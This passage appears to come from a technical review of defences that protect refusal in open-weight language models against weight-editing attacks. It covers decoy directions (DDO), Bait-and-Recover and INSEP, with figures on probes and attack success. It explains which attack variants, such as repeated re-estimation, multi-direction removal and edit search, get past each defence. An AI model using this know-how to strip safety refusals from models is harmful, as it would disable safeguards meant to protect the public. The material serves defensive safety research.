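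The same reasoning applies to any fixed linear transformation M of the activations. If each activation h becomes Mh, the difference in means r becomes Mr, which is what the attacker measures on the defended model.

Muhamed and colleagues tried three disguises of this kind on Llama-3-8B. Attacks that recomputed the refusal direction succeeded on 92% of prompts when the disguise added a proportional decoy, 86% when a small weight update pushed harmful activations towards random targets, and 68% when the disguise rotated the refusal direction. They call the second method representation rerouting, a name also used for the Circuit Breakers defence, but theirs is a quick weight edit and Circuit Breakers requires training. Attacks on the undefended model succeeded on 80% of prompts in comparable tests, so the first two disguises gave no protection.

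With a squared decoy, activations no longer lie along one line, so removing the difference in means does not necessarily erase all the differences between prompts. This is an advantage over a linear disguise, but the model may still fail to refuse.

### Training the decoy

Muhamed and colleagues freeze the original weights and use gradient descent to choose the decoy directions u, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The training loss has four terms:

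- Refusal preservation rewards the model for continuing harmful prompts with a refusal.
- Benign retention penalises changes in the model's output on harmless prompts.
- Estimator confusion simulates the attack during training. It recomputes the difference in means on the current weights, removes it, and penalises any difference between the model's outputs with and without the removal.
- First-token anchoring rewards the model for ranking openings such as "I" or "Sorry" above openings such as "Sure" or "Here" on harmful prompts.

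The last term prevents the model from satisfying the other terms by starting with "Sure, I'd be happy to" and changing to a refusal mid-sentence. A model that has begun to agree may well continue to agree when it actually generates text.

The table gives the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B after standard ablation, averaged over four versions of the attack and three judges.

| Version | Attack success rate |
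|---|---|
| Full DDO | 1.8% |
| Without benign retention | 22.4% |
| Without first-token anchoring | 41.8% |
| Without estimator confusion | 43.2% |
| Random decoy directions, no training | 72.3% |
| No defence | 85.1% |

The table has no version without refusal preservation, so the contribution of that term is unknown.

Random decoys were also perpendicular to the refusal direction. The size of a decoy when its neuron writes it depends on a, β and s, not on the direction of u, so the random decoys were just as large when written if the constants were the same in both versions, which the comparison implies. They still let through 72.3% of harmful requests. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that a decoy has to be trained to dominate the attacker's contrast. Because size and angle alone were not enough, the difference must arise in how later layers respond to the decoy.

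Random decoys did better on some other models. In a separate comparison using one version of the attack and one judge, attacks succeeded on 2% of prompts for Yi, 10% for Qwen3, 42% for Llama-3-8B and 53% for GLM-4. The best way to install a decoy also varied by model, with no simple rule for predicting it. Overwriting the chosen neurons worked better than adding the decoy to their existing weights on GLM-4, where the attack success rates were 2% and 48% respectively, but much worse on Mistral-7B, where they were 42% and 0%.

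The developer therefore has to try both installation methods. One training run takes about two minutes on a single data-centre GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences. Muhamed and colleagues tried 15 settings for each method on each main model.

### A limit on the overlap

The theoretical case for DDO is a bound that limits how much the directions the attacker removes can overlap with the refusal directions. Overlap ranges from 0, when all the removed directions are perpendicular to the refusal directions, to 1, when the two sets share a direction.

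Suppose the attacker removes k directions at one layer, choosing those along which harmful and harmless activations differ most strongly. The theorem splits the measured differences into the decoy and everything else. Let σ_k be the strength of the k-th strongest decoy mode, where a mode is an independent pattern in how the decoy varies across prompts. Let ρ be the strength of everything else, and ρ_R the strength of the part of it that lies in the refusal directions. Provided σ_k is greater than ρ,

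overlap ≤ ρ_R/(σ_k − ρ)

The decoy contributes nothing along the refusal directions, so the refusal content of the measured differences is at most ρ_R. The remainder can cancel at most ρ of the decoy, so each of the attacker's k directions has a strength of at least σ_k − ρ. The share of refusal in what the attacker removes is therefore at most ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ).

A developer can't make every mode strong, because large decoys disturb the model. Let the total energy of the decoy be B, the square root of the sum of the squared mode strengths. The best protection against k directions comes from dividing the energy evenly, which gives each mode a strength of B/√k. With ρ_R = 1, ρ = 2 and B = 12, the bound becomes:

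| Directions removed | Strength of each mode | Bound on the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1/(12 − 2) = 0.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/(6 − 2) = 0.25 |
| 16 | 3 | 1/(3 − 2) = 1 |

An overlap cannot exceed 1, so the last row offers no protection. The defender therefore has to guess how many directions an attacker will remove. Putting all the energy into one mode gives the best guarantee against one direction but none against two. Spreading it over four modes extends the guarantee to four directions but weakens it against one, because the strongest mode has strength 6 instead of 12.

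Adding neurons does not add modes if they all read the same number a, because their outputs rise and fall together. Muhamed and colleagues therefore built versions in which groups of neurons read slightly different directions, each tilted at random away from the refusal direction. With a single reader, the strongest mode measured 158.8 and the next 0.17. With four groups of tilted readers, the values were 82.6 and 5.59. Tilting made the second mode much stronger, but the energy was still divided very unevenly.

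The theorem also assumes that the decoy is perpendicular to every refusal direction. Training enforces this only for the one direction the developer estimated. If a model has a cone of refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, the decoy may have some component along the others.

### A small overlap can still remove refusal

Although the bound limits an angle, the developer needs to know whether the model still refuses, and those can come apart completely. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal component exceeds 2. With a large decoy in the second coordinate, a harmful prompt averages (4,20) and a harmless one (1,1). The difference in means is (3,19), and its overlap with the refusal direction is

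3/√(3² + 19²) ≈ 0.16

The attacker's direction therefore points almost entirely at the decoy. Removing that direction nevertheless gives (0.82, −0.13) for both prompts. The harmful prompt's refusal component drops from 4 to 0.82, below the threshold, so the model answers.

A decoy ten times larger doesn't help. The averages become (4,200) and (1,10), the overlap falls to about 0.016, and both prompts end up with a refusal component of 0.84. The projection reduces the refusal component by the activation's component along the attacker's direction multiplied by the overlap. Enlarging the decoy increases the first factor about as much as it reduces the second. Removing the exact difference in means always makes the two averages equal at that layer, whatever the size of the decoy.

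Connecting the angle to behaviour requires a further assumption. In an appendix, Muhamed and colleagues assume that an attack raises the compliance rate by at most L times the overlap, where L is some constant. They call this a modelling assumption. If it holds, an overlap of at most ε limits the rise in compliance to Lε. In the example, compliance on the harmful prompt goes from 0 to 100%, so L would have to be at least 6.4 with the smaller decoy and about 63 with the larger one. No fixed L works for every decoy size. The conclusion about refusal depends entirely on this assumption, which the theorem does not justify.

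DDO most likely works so well against a single estimate because the attacker estimates a direction at every layer while the decoys are active, then removes all of them together. After removals in earlier layers delete the decoy, a later layer may write a new refusal signal that has no decoy beside it. Suppose the averages at that point are (4,0) for harmful prompts and (1,0) for harmless ones. The attacker's estimate for this layer still points along (3,19) because it was made with the decoy present. Removing that direction lowers the harmful prompt's refusal component only from 4 to 3.90, so the model still refuses.

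In this situation a small overlap protects refusal, because there is no large decoy for the overlap to multiply. Muhamed and colleagues do not isolate this effect, so it is a conjecture. The conjecture is consistent with the results for random decoys, since training could select decoys that later layers handle in the required way. It also implies that an attacker who estimates again with the first removals in place would be misled less.

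### Results against one estimate and an automated search

DDO lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 85.1% to 1.8% when the attacker recomputed the direction on the defended model. On five other models, it lowered the rate from between 66.5% and 90.7% to 8.0% or less. The rate was below 10% on seven more models with up to 24 billion parameters.

Collecting more prompts didn't help the attacker. The attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B stayed between 6% and 12%, with no upward trend, as the number of prompts per class rose from 32 to 1,024. The decoy therefore biases the average itself and does not rely on the attacker having too little data.

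The side effects were modest. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of ten, fell from 7.89 to 7.38. The model fully answered 91.6% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, down from 94.8%. A further edit that removes a direction associated with false refusals raised this to 99.2% without weakening protection against standard ablation.

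The automated edit search is a harder test. It got harmful replies to 88.7% of harmful prompts without a defence and 18% with DDO, varying by about 3 points between repeated searches. This is good evidence that the decoy does more than defeat one fixed calculation. Muhamed and colleagues did not measure reply quality after the search, so it is uncertain how useful the edited models would be.

A variant of DDO meant to better resist this search made additional changes in weight matrices that the search can't edit. The attack success rate instead rose to 58.7%, which suggests that the developer can't assume a change is safe from the search just because the search can't edit it. Attempts to identify and undo the decoy edit had partial success, with an attack success rate of at most 17%, compared with 80% for the undefended model.

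### Eight rounds of re-estimation

In repeated re-estimation, the attacker removes the difference in means, measures it again on what is left, and removes the new direction too. For this test, Muhamed and colleagues used a version of DDO with eight groups of tilted readers, because the theory suggests that a decoy with one mode should fail once the attacker removes more than one direction. The 1.8% and 18% figures above are for the simpler version.

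The table gives results on Llama-3-8B, with MT-Bench scores in the quality columns. An attacker can stop after any round, so security depends on the worst round.

| Defence | Success in round 1 | Worst success rate | Quality before attack | Quality in the worst round | Quality after round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% (round 1) | 7.89 | 7.47 | 6.02 |
| RepBend | 4% | 58% (round 7) | 7.69 | 6.62 | 6.17 |
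| ReFAT | 3% | 60% (round 7) | 7.37 | 3.46 | 4.01 |
| DDO | 0% | 65% (round 5) | 7.67 | 6.17 | 5.82 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 75% (round 3) | 7.73 | 7.11 | 5.90 |

All four defences stopped nearly every attack in the first round, but each failed on more than half of the prompts in some later round. A test that stopped after one estimate would have found attack success rates of only 0 to 4%. The model defended with Circuit Breakers ended up no more resistant than the undefended model, and it still wrote good replies after the attack.

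DDO's rate rose from 0% in the first round to 10%, 28%, 29% and then 65%. This is roughly consistent with each removal uncovering refusal signals that the decoy had hidden from the previous estimate. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover this attack, because each removal changes the activations and therefore the contrast the attacker measures next.

More rounds do not always help the attacker. On the undefended model, the success rate fell from 73% in the first round to 34% in the fourth, and later rose back to 69%. The later directions may include features the model needs for other purposes. Quality also varies between rounds. RepBend's quality score fell to 4.00 after the first round, then rose to 8.29 after the second, above its score before the attack. A quality score from a single round is therefore weak evidence about lasting damage.

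ReFAT's low rates are the least reassuring. Over six rounds they stayed below 10%, but the model's quality score ranged from 2.46 to 4.40. The attack had broken the model, so the low rates are weak evidence that it was still refusing.

Muhamed and colleagues deal with this problem by defining a measure, the highest success rate among attacks that leave the model's quality above a chosen floor. They don't seem to report it for these runs, but it can be calculated from their figures.

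| Defence | Worst success rate with quality of at least 7 | Worst success rate with quality of at least 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 75% | 75% |
| RepBend | 43% | 58% |
| DDO | 28% | 65% |

None of the attacks on ReFAT left a model that met either quality floor. DDO looks better than RepBend if the attacker wants a model that writes nearly as well as the original, and slightly worse if a moderate loss is acceptable. DDO did not prevent the attack, but it increased the resulting loss of quality. Reaching 65% lowered quality by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for reaching 73% on the undefended model.

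A second version of DDO, with settings tuned separately for repeated re-estimation, did better than RepBend at both floors, with attack success rates of 31% and 52%. At the higher floor, it did slightly worse than the untuned DDO. But without a floor, the attack success rate against it reached 75% in round 8, when the quality score was only 2.95. The comparison also favours DDO somewhat, since the trained defences were public checkpoints that nobody had tuned against this attack.

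These differences are too small to rank the defences with confidence. If the test used 100 prompts, as the paper's comparable tests did, the 7-point gap between DDO and RepBend is about one standard error. Muhamed and colleagues claimed in an earlier abstract, listed by the ICML conference, that DDO "matches" trained defences on this test. In the later version they call the results comparable, which is fairer.

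One classifier judged all the replies, whereas three judges scored standard ablation. That classifier marked 32% of the Circuit Breakers model's replies as harmful before any attack, compared with an average of 11.3% across three judges on direct harmful requests in the main comparison. Some of the apparent failures of Circuit Breakers may therefore be due to the choice of judge, though this can't easily explain a rise from 0% to 75%.

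Muhamed and colleagues ran the eight rounds only on Llama-3-8B, and their main edit-search comparison covers the same model. The other models' low rates under standard ablation are weak evidence of how they would fare against repeated search.

### Removing several directions at once

An attacker can also estimate several directions from one set of activations and remove them together. Muhamed and colleagues tested this attack in two experiments, and the results seem to conflict. The first used DDO with one reader aligned with the refusal direction. The second used versions with one, two, four or eight neurons per layer, each with a tilted reader. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B.

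| Directions removed per layer | One reader, first experiment | One reader, second experiment | Four readers | Eight readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 16% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 21% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 29% | 2% | 1% | 8% |
| 16 | 39% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 32 | 79% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

In theory, a decoy with one strong mode is guaranteed to work only if the attacker removes a single direction. The first experiment agrees with this. The attack's success rate rises steadily as the attacker removes more directions, reaching 79% at 32 directions, compared with 80% on the undefended model.

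The more varied readers can't fully explain the better results in the second experiment, though Muhamed and colleagues attribute the results to them. The single-reader version also improved. When the attacker removed 16 directions, it let through 5% of requests, compared with 39% in the first experiment. A single neuron in a layer still has only one reading direction, even if that direction is tilted, so the bound does not predict this improvement.

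The two experiments may have used different settings or training runs. Damage to the models may also have lowered the rates in the second experiment, because removing 16 directions changes the activations much more than removing one. The second experiment has no measure of reply quality that could test this.

The second experiment also supports the trade-off less strongly than Muhamed and colleagues suggest. Against one direction, protection worsened as the number of readers rose from one to four, but it improved again with eight. Against 16 directions, the claimed benefit of more readers is a fall from 5% to 2%, or three prompts in a hundred. The measured mode strengths are better evidence that tilted readers change the decoy as intended. It is still uncertain whether this protects refusal against many directions. For a single-reader decoy, the 79% from the first experiment is the safer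 figure to plan around.

### A decoy with a repair in the next layer

*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to separate what an attacker measures from what the model uses. One small trained addition, the bait, distorts the residual stream at a layer where the attacker reads it. A second addition in the next layer repairs the distortion before it affects the reply. Training updates the two separately because the repair objective would otherwise tend to erase the bait. The developer then merges both into the model's ordinary weights.

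Gao and colleagues train the bait to reduce separability, which they measure as the squared distance between the means of the harmful and harmless classes, divided by the spread within each class. On Qwen3-4B, separability fell by about a quarter to a half at the bait layers. Much of the signal therefore remains readable, which helps explain why the protection is partial.

Gao and colleagues tested four Qwen and Gemma models against the automated edit search. They reported the lowest refusal rate the search achieved while keeping the change in the model's ordinary behaviour within a set limit. They measured this change with KL divergence, which is zero when the edit leaves the probability of every possible next word unchanged. With a limit of 0.10, the average refusal rate after the attack was 16.25% for the undefended models and 71.75% for the defended ones. With a looser limit of 1.0, the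 rates fell to 3.75% and 54%. The defence had little effect on scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU general-knowledge test, but it lowered the smallest model's instruction-following score by almost 4 points.

Some results were weaker than the averages. At the looser limit, Qwen3-8B refused only 33% of harmful prompts. On both Qwen models, the defence also made one form of the search more effective. When the search used a separate direction for each layer and the limit was 0.10, the undefended models refused 94% and 99% of harmful prompts, while the defended ones refused 81% and 88%. The bait can evidently make some estimates more useful to the attacker. The defence still helped overall, because an attacker would have used the more effective form of the search on the undefended models.

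Gao and colleagues tested their method only against a search based on the difference in means, and they acknowledge that other estimators might get past the bait. They did not test it against repeated re-estimation or compare it with other defences. Brugere and colleagues ran their comparison of defences before the two decoy papers appeared, so there is no independent evidence for either method.

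## Probe measurements: what can still be read after the linear signal is suppressed

The decoy defences leave the refusal signal in place and try to mislead the attacker about where it is. INSEP changes the signal by training harmful and harmless activations to overlap along the difference in means. Brugere and colleagues used probes to test what remains readable after this training. They then removed what the best linear probe had found to see whether the model would stop refusing.

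### How INSEP trains a model

At each layer, INSEP takes the activation at the last token of the prompt and computes p, its component along the difference in means. The layer's separability is

(mean p on harmful prompts − mean p on harmless prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts)

If the two means are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the separability is (3 − 1)²/(0.5 + 0.5) = 4. Halving every activation gives (1.5 − 0.5)²/(0.125 + 0.125), which is still 4, so shrinking the activations doesn't lower the ratio. Training lowers it by bringing the means together and spreading out the prompts within each class. On Llama-3.2-1B, the gap between the means fell from 2.13 to 0.09 over the standard 150 steps, while the standard deviation within a class rose from 0.39 to 1.33.

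INSEP recomputes the difference in means at every step, because an attacker would estimate it on the finished model. By default, the loss includes only the layer with the highest separability at that step.

At each step, INSEP samples 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and trains on the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, since these are the hardest to make overlap. To choose them, it first fixes the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average relative to their spread, then scores each prompt on that axis. Searching every direction wouldn't work, because with more dimensions than prompts, some direction separates any batch perfectly. Frank's probes fitted shuffled labels for the same reason.

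There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 prompts out of 128. Brugere and colleagues sketch a proof that the best 64 are always consecutive when the prompts are sorted by score. That leaves 65 candidate groups per class, and 65² = 4,225 pairs to compare.

Three further losses preserve the model's behaviour. The developer first records how the original model replies to the training prompts. One loss keeps its refusals of harmful prompts likely, and another does the same for its answers to harmless ones. Both leave out prompts that the original model handled wrongly. The third trains the model to refuse even when its reply has already opened with agreement. With the default weights, the total is

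4 × (separability / separability before training) + 4 × refusal loss + 2 × answer loss + 2 × loss for refusing after agreement

Training adjusts only a small set of added weights in the matrices that write to the residual stream.

### Which parts of the training matter

Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B with one part missing at a time. The table gives harm scores under three attacks: removing the difference in means, removing several local directions, and the automated edit search. The last column is the composite score, which combines safety with the quality of the model's replies.

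| Version | Difference in means | Local directions | Automated search | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.878 |
| Random choice of prompts and layers | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.856 |
| No refusal loss | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.156 | 0.798 |
| No loss for refusing after agreement | 0.270 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.774 |
| No separability loss | 0.381 | 0.391 | 0.439 | 0.705 |
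| No answer loss | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 0.486 |
| No defence | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.471 |

Among the versions that still work as chat models, the one without the separability loss did worst. When the difference in means was removed, its harm score was seven times that of full INSEP, so the overlap does contribute to the protection. It isn't responsible for all of it, because harm under that attack fell from 0.801 with no defence to 0.381 with the behavioural losses alone, which is more than half of the reduction achieved by full INSEP.

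Against attacks that use local directions, the behavioural losses alone raised harm from 0.197 with no defence to 0.391. Adding the separability loss lowered it to 0.076.

The elaborate method of choosing prompts adds little. Choosing them at random lowered the composite by 0.022, not much more than the standard errors of 0.010 and 0.013. Without the answer loss, harm was very low, but only 59% of the model's replies were coherent. The figures for the automated search are noisy. When Brugere and colleagues trained the full version with the same settings in a separate experiment, harm under the search was 0.171 instead of 0.076.

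### What the probes could read

Brugere and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.2-1B. They fitted each probe to layer 8 activations from 864 prompts per class, then scored it on other prompts. The table gives the AUC before training and its range over three INSEP training runs.

| Reader | Undefended | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.000 | 0.533–0.594 |
| Best linear probe | 1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |
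| RBF kernel probe | 1.000 | 0.949–0.965 |
| RBF kernel probe on rescaled activations | 1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |
| Length of the activation vector | 0.506 | 0.508–0.541 |

In a separate measurement, the difference in means scored 0.488 and the best linear probe scored 0.999. INSEP thus reduces the attacker's usual method to roughly guessing, but another linear method still works almost perfectly.

The kernel probes are nonlinear, but they can also use linear differences, and nearly perfect linear separation was still possible after INSEP. Their success is therefore not evidence that INSEP moved the signal into a nonlinear form. On the original activations, the kernel probe did slightly worse than the linear one.

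The linear probe's success is consistent with the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, which rules out any gain from a linear probe only when the means are exactly equal. INSEP reduced the squared distance between the means from 5.06 to 0.05, so the distance fell about tenfold, from 2.2 to 0.2. A gap of 0.2 is enough for a linear probe if the activations vary very little along a direction in which the means differ.

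The linear signal also weakened, though the AUC stayed high. Brugere and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance, which is the gap between the means in units of the spread along the best linear direction. It fell from 18.6 to 4.7 over the standard training. But if scores follow a bell curve, a distance of 4.7 still gives an AUC above 0.999, so the drop barely affects the probe. Training for six times as long reduced the distance to 2.7 and left the AUC at 0.996, so longer training of the same kind doesn't seem to defeat linear probes.

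Even the attacker's usual estimate picks up some signal on the defended model, although removing the direction it finds has little effect. When Brugere and colleagues estimated the difference in means from separate sets of prompts, the directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, compared with 0.99 on the undefended model. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would average close to 0. The similarity varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, but an attacker can often find much the same direction twice.

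### Why one linear reader fails and another succeeds

A linear probe can fail because the class means are close together, or because it gives too much weight to coordinates that vary for reasons unrelated to harmfulness. Suppose the harmful mean minus the harmless mean is (1,1), and that within each class the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.1 for the first and 20 for the second.

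Reading along the difference in means amounts to adding the coordinates, so the noise in the second swamps the gap. The separability is

2/(200 + 200) = 0.005

and if the scores follow a bell curve, the AUC is about 0.53. A reader that uses only the first coordinate has a separability of 1²/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 and an AUC of practically 1.

Whitening is a systematic way to find the better reader. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and it removes any correlation between coordinates. Here it means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the difference (1,1) into (10, 0.05). After whitening, the difference in means points almost entirely along the reliable coordinate. For the original activations, this corresponds to dividing each part of the difference by its variance, which gives the weights (100, 0.0025). The general formula is

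w = Σ⁻¹r

where r is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary within a class and how the coordinates vary together. This w is the "best linear probe" in the table, except that Brugere and colleagues slightly adjusted Σ to make the estimate stable. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), w and r point the same way only if r is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying r by Σ changes its length but not its direction.

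INSEP moves the model towards the situation in the example. Along the difference in means, the gap almost closes and the spread more than triples, while other directions keep a small gap with even less spread.

The whitened direction is good for reading, but not necessarily a good one to remove. Its weights, (100, 0.0025), describe how to tell the classes apart. Multiplying them by the variances, (0.01, 400), gives back (1, 1), which is the average change in activations from one class to the other. Later layers may respond to that change without using the weights that suit a probe.

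In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether the directions that best detect a concept also best change a model's behaviour. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models, using a series of directions running from a whitened one to the difference in means. The directions that detected the concepts best had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But adding a direction to the activations changed behaviour most when the direction was closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best detecting direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means, with side effects on unrelated text held equal. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect. Sadeghi and Becker didn't study refusal, and they added directions instead of removing them, so their results make it plausible,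 but don't establish, that the best directions for detecting refusal differ from the best ones for changing it.

### Removing the best linear separator

Brugere and colleagues tested the split for refusal directly by removing either the difference in means or the whitened direction, using the same layer, strength and prompts for both. Before removal, the undefended Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.08.

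| Model | Direction removed | AUC along it | Harm after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Undefended | Whitened | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| INSEP | Whitened | 0.999 | 0.036 |

The undefended model serves as a control, showing that removing a whitened direction can weaken refusal. Removing it there raised harm from 0.08 to about 0.40. On the INSEP-defended model, the whitened direction separated the prompts just as well, but removing it left harm below 0.08, the undefended model's level before any attack.

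This is the paper's clearest evidence that reading a signal and disabling refusal are different problems. An attacker can have a nearly perfect probe of a defended model and still gain nothing by removing the signal it detects.

This evidence covers only one direction at a time, though, in a model with a billion parameters. Removing the whitened direction doesn't generally make the means equal, so other linear differences can remain. The matched comparison also didn't use the strongest available attack. On the same undefended model, the automated edit search reached a harm score of 0.83, compared with 0.54 for the attack used here.

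The probe scores also come from the defended model before anyone edits it. If an attacker removes the exact difference in means at some layer, the means there become equal, and even the whitened probe loses its advantage on the prompts used for the estimate. Since the model still refuses, it must carry the information some other way, perhaps in nonlinear structure at that layer, at other token positions, or in layers where the difference in means points in another direction. Probing the model again after the edit would help distinguish these possibilities.

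### Whether the separator reads content or refusal

Brugere and colleagues conclude that the whitened direction tracks the content of the prompt rather than the decision to refuse. Their evidence is that, even before INSEP training, the same direction separates harmful from harmless prompts at the model's first layer, where little of the computation that determines the reply can have taken place.

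Independent experiments provide good evidence that probes can separate such prompts by their wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using several of the same prompt collections as Brugere and colleagues. Classifiers trained on first-layer activations were 94 to 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. Simple classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate.

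They then replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their probes still labelled 63 to 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful. When they rephrased the harmless requests so that they no longer resembled typical harmful ones, the probes labelled at least 83% correctly. A small neural-network probe made much the same errors as the linear ones, so a nonlinear probe doesn't necessarily detect more than phrasing.

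Wording probably explains only part of the probes' performance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) concludes that probes "only partly" read anything beyond the words. The probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

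A probe could also read the model's own judgement of harm, which can be separate from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the two, and later work on other models found the same. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 between a direction that cleanly separates harmful prompts and the direction associated with refusal. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer between the harm direction and the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal. Both results make it plausible that a model could have a readable harm signal whose removal leaves refusal intact.

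The first-layer evidence is still weaker than it looks. It shows that the separator can work from early information alone, but by layer 8 the same direction could also carry part of the decision to refuse. The undefended model shows that a separator that works from the first layer onwards can still affect refusal. Its prompts are just as easy to separate at the first layer, yet removing its whitened direction at the tested layer produced a large rise in harm.

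A more cautious interpretation is that INSEP removed whatever part of the separator affected refusal and left the part that tracks content. To test this, researchers would need prompts where the model's behaviour doesn't match the content, such as alarming but harmless requests that it answers, or harmful ones that it accepts. Brugere and colleagues compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions, for which the model's decision nearly always matches the content. The practical result holds either way, because removing the separator did not stop refusal.

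### Estimates from other prompts

The near-chance readings come from prompts in INSEP's own training pool, and most of the paper's attacks use prompts that largely overlap with that pool. A real attacker could use different prompts, and INSEP may have hidden the signal only on the kinds it trained on.

Brugere and colleagues tested this with CatQA, a collection of harmful questions that shares no prompts with the training pool. The difference in means became more informative, with an AUC of 0.65, but removing it from the defended model gave a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. Some of the linear signal therefore returns on unfamiliar prompts, but not in a form that lets the attacker stop refusal.

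They conclude that robustness doesn't depend on the attacker's prompts, provided the training prompts are diverse enough to cover them. One additional collection can't show that this condition holds in general, and it isn't obvious how a developer should meet it. Adding paraphrased and translated versions of the harmful prompts enlarged the pool from 1,627 to 5,056 but barely changed the results on Llama-3.2-1B. A collection of 50,050 harmful prompts did worse than either pool.

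A particular concern is that an attacker who compared harmful and harmless requests about the same subject might estimate a different direction from the one INSEP suppresses. The main attacks compare harmful requests with Alpaca, a set of general instructions on mostly unrelated subjects. He and colleagues proved that equalising two classes overall can force them to differ within a topic. The CatQA test changed the source of the harmful questions but did not match the topics of the harmful and harmless requests.

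### Estimates from other token positions

INSEP normally reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt. Brugere and colleagues estimated the difference in means at each of the last five positions on Llama-3.2-1B. Depending on the position, removing this difference gave harm scores of 0.29 to 0.76 on the undefended model and 0.03 to 0.13 on the defended one. Some protection therefore extends to positions that the separability loss did not use.

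An attacker who can choose among positions does better. Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose both the layer and the position for three kinds of weight edit, and recorded the worst harm score for each model. They also trained a version of INSEP that reduces separability at all five positions. The table also includes two of the earlier trained defences, ART and Circuit Breakers.

| Defence | Worst-case harm |
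|---|---|
| INSEP, five positions | 0.133 |
| INSEP, last position only | 0.328 |
| ART | 0.538 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.776 |
| None | 0.795 |

The wider search more than doubled the highest average harm on standard INSEP, which was 0.146 when the same three edits used only the last position. INSEP's protection therefore also depends on the estimate used in training, though less than that of the earlier defences Brugere and colleagues criticise for this weakness.

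Defending all five positions largely closed the gap but took 500 training steps instead of 150. The average composite score hardly changed (0.671 compared with 0.667). The worst-case harm varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.076, so a developer would have to test the particular model before releasing it. The test gave the attacker the same five positions that the defence covered, so it doesn't show what would happen with estimates from earlier in the prompt.

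### The untested nonlinear edit

Brugere and colleagues fitted kernel probes to the activations and recorded how well the probes separated the prompts, but did not use them to change the weights. The whitened direction, which is linear, is the only separator they both read and removed in these tests. The low harm scores therefore provide no direct evidence about attacks that estimate refusal nonlinearly.

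Brugere and colleagues know of no such attack but expect one. The closest work they discuss is the sparse-autoencoder study by Yeo and colleagues, which suppresses features while the model runs and doesn't produce an edited model that others could download.

The boundary between linear and nonlinear methods is not sharp, because a nonlinear predictor can be used to find linear directions. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes recursive feature machines, which fit a kernel predictor and identify the directions that most affect its output. An attack that estimates a refusal subspace this way could be classed as nonlinear for its predictor or linear for its edit. Brugere and colleagues list such an attack but did not test it, and its effect on INSEP is unknown.

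They also did not test an attacker who re-optimises a direction on the defended model. Such an attacker would choose the direction by its effect on the model's replies, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended models, and wouldn't need it to separate the two classes. The probe results therefore don't show whether this search would succeed.

The automated edit search is only a partial substitute because it chooses edits by their effects but builds them from the difference in means. Brugere and colleagues say this explains its low harm on INSEP, since the search has nothing left to optimise once training has destroyed that estimate. A search that didn't start from the difference in means wouldn't have this limitation, and might find a direction that the estimate misses, like the one Xie and colleagues found in a model defended with Circuit Breakers.

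## The same defences compared under several attacks

The published figures are not comparable enough to rank these defences. According to Brugere and colleagues, each earlier paper on a defence against abliteration also tested at most one such attack. To get comparable results, they ran seven defences against five attacks on eight models.

Four of the defences target abliteration directly: INSEP, ReFAT, ART and AMRA. The other three are Circuit Breakers, LAT and Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning. These are broader safety methods that might also protect refusal. The attacks were:

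- Difference-in-means ablation, which removes the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations.
- Affine concept editing, which removes the same direction but adds an offset based on the harmless average.
- Multi-direction ablation, which removes several local directions estimated from the harmful activations.
- Automated edit search, which tries many edits built on the difference in means and keeps the best.
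- Prefilling, which supplies an agreeable opening for the model's reply and leaves the weights alone.

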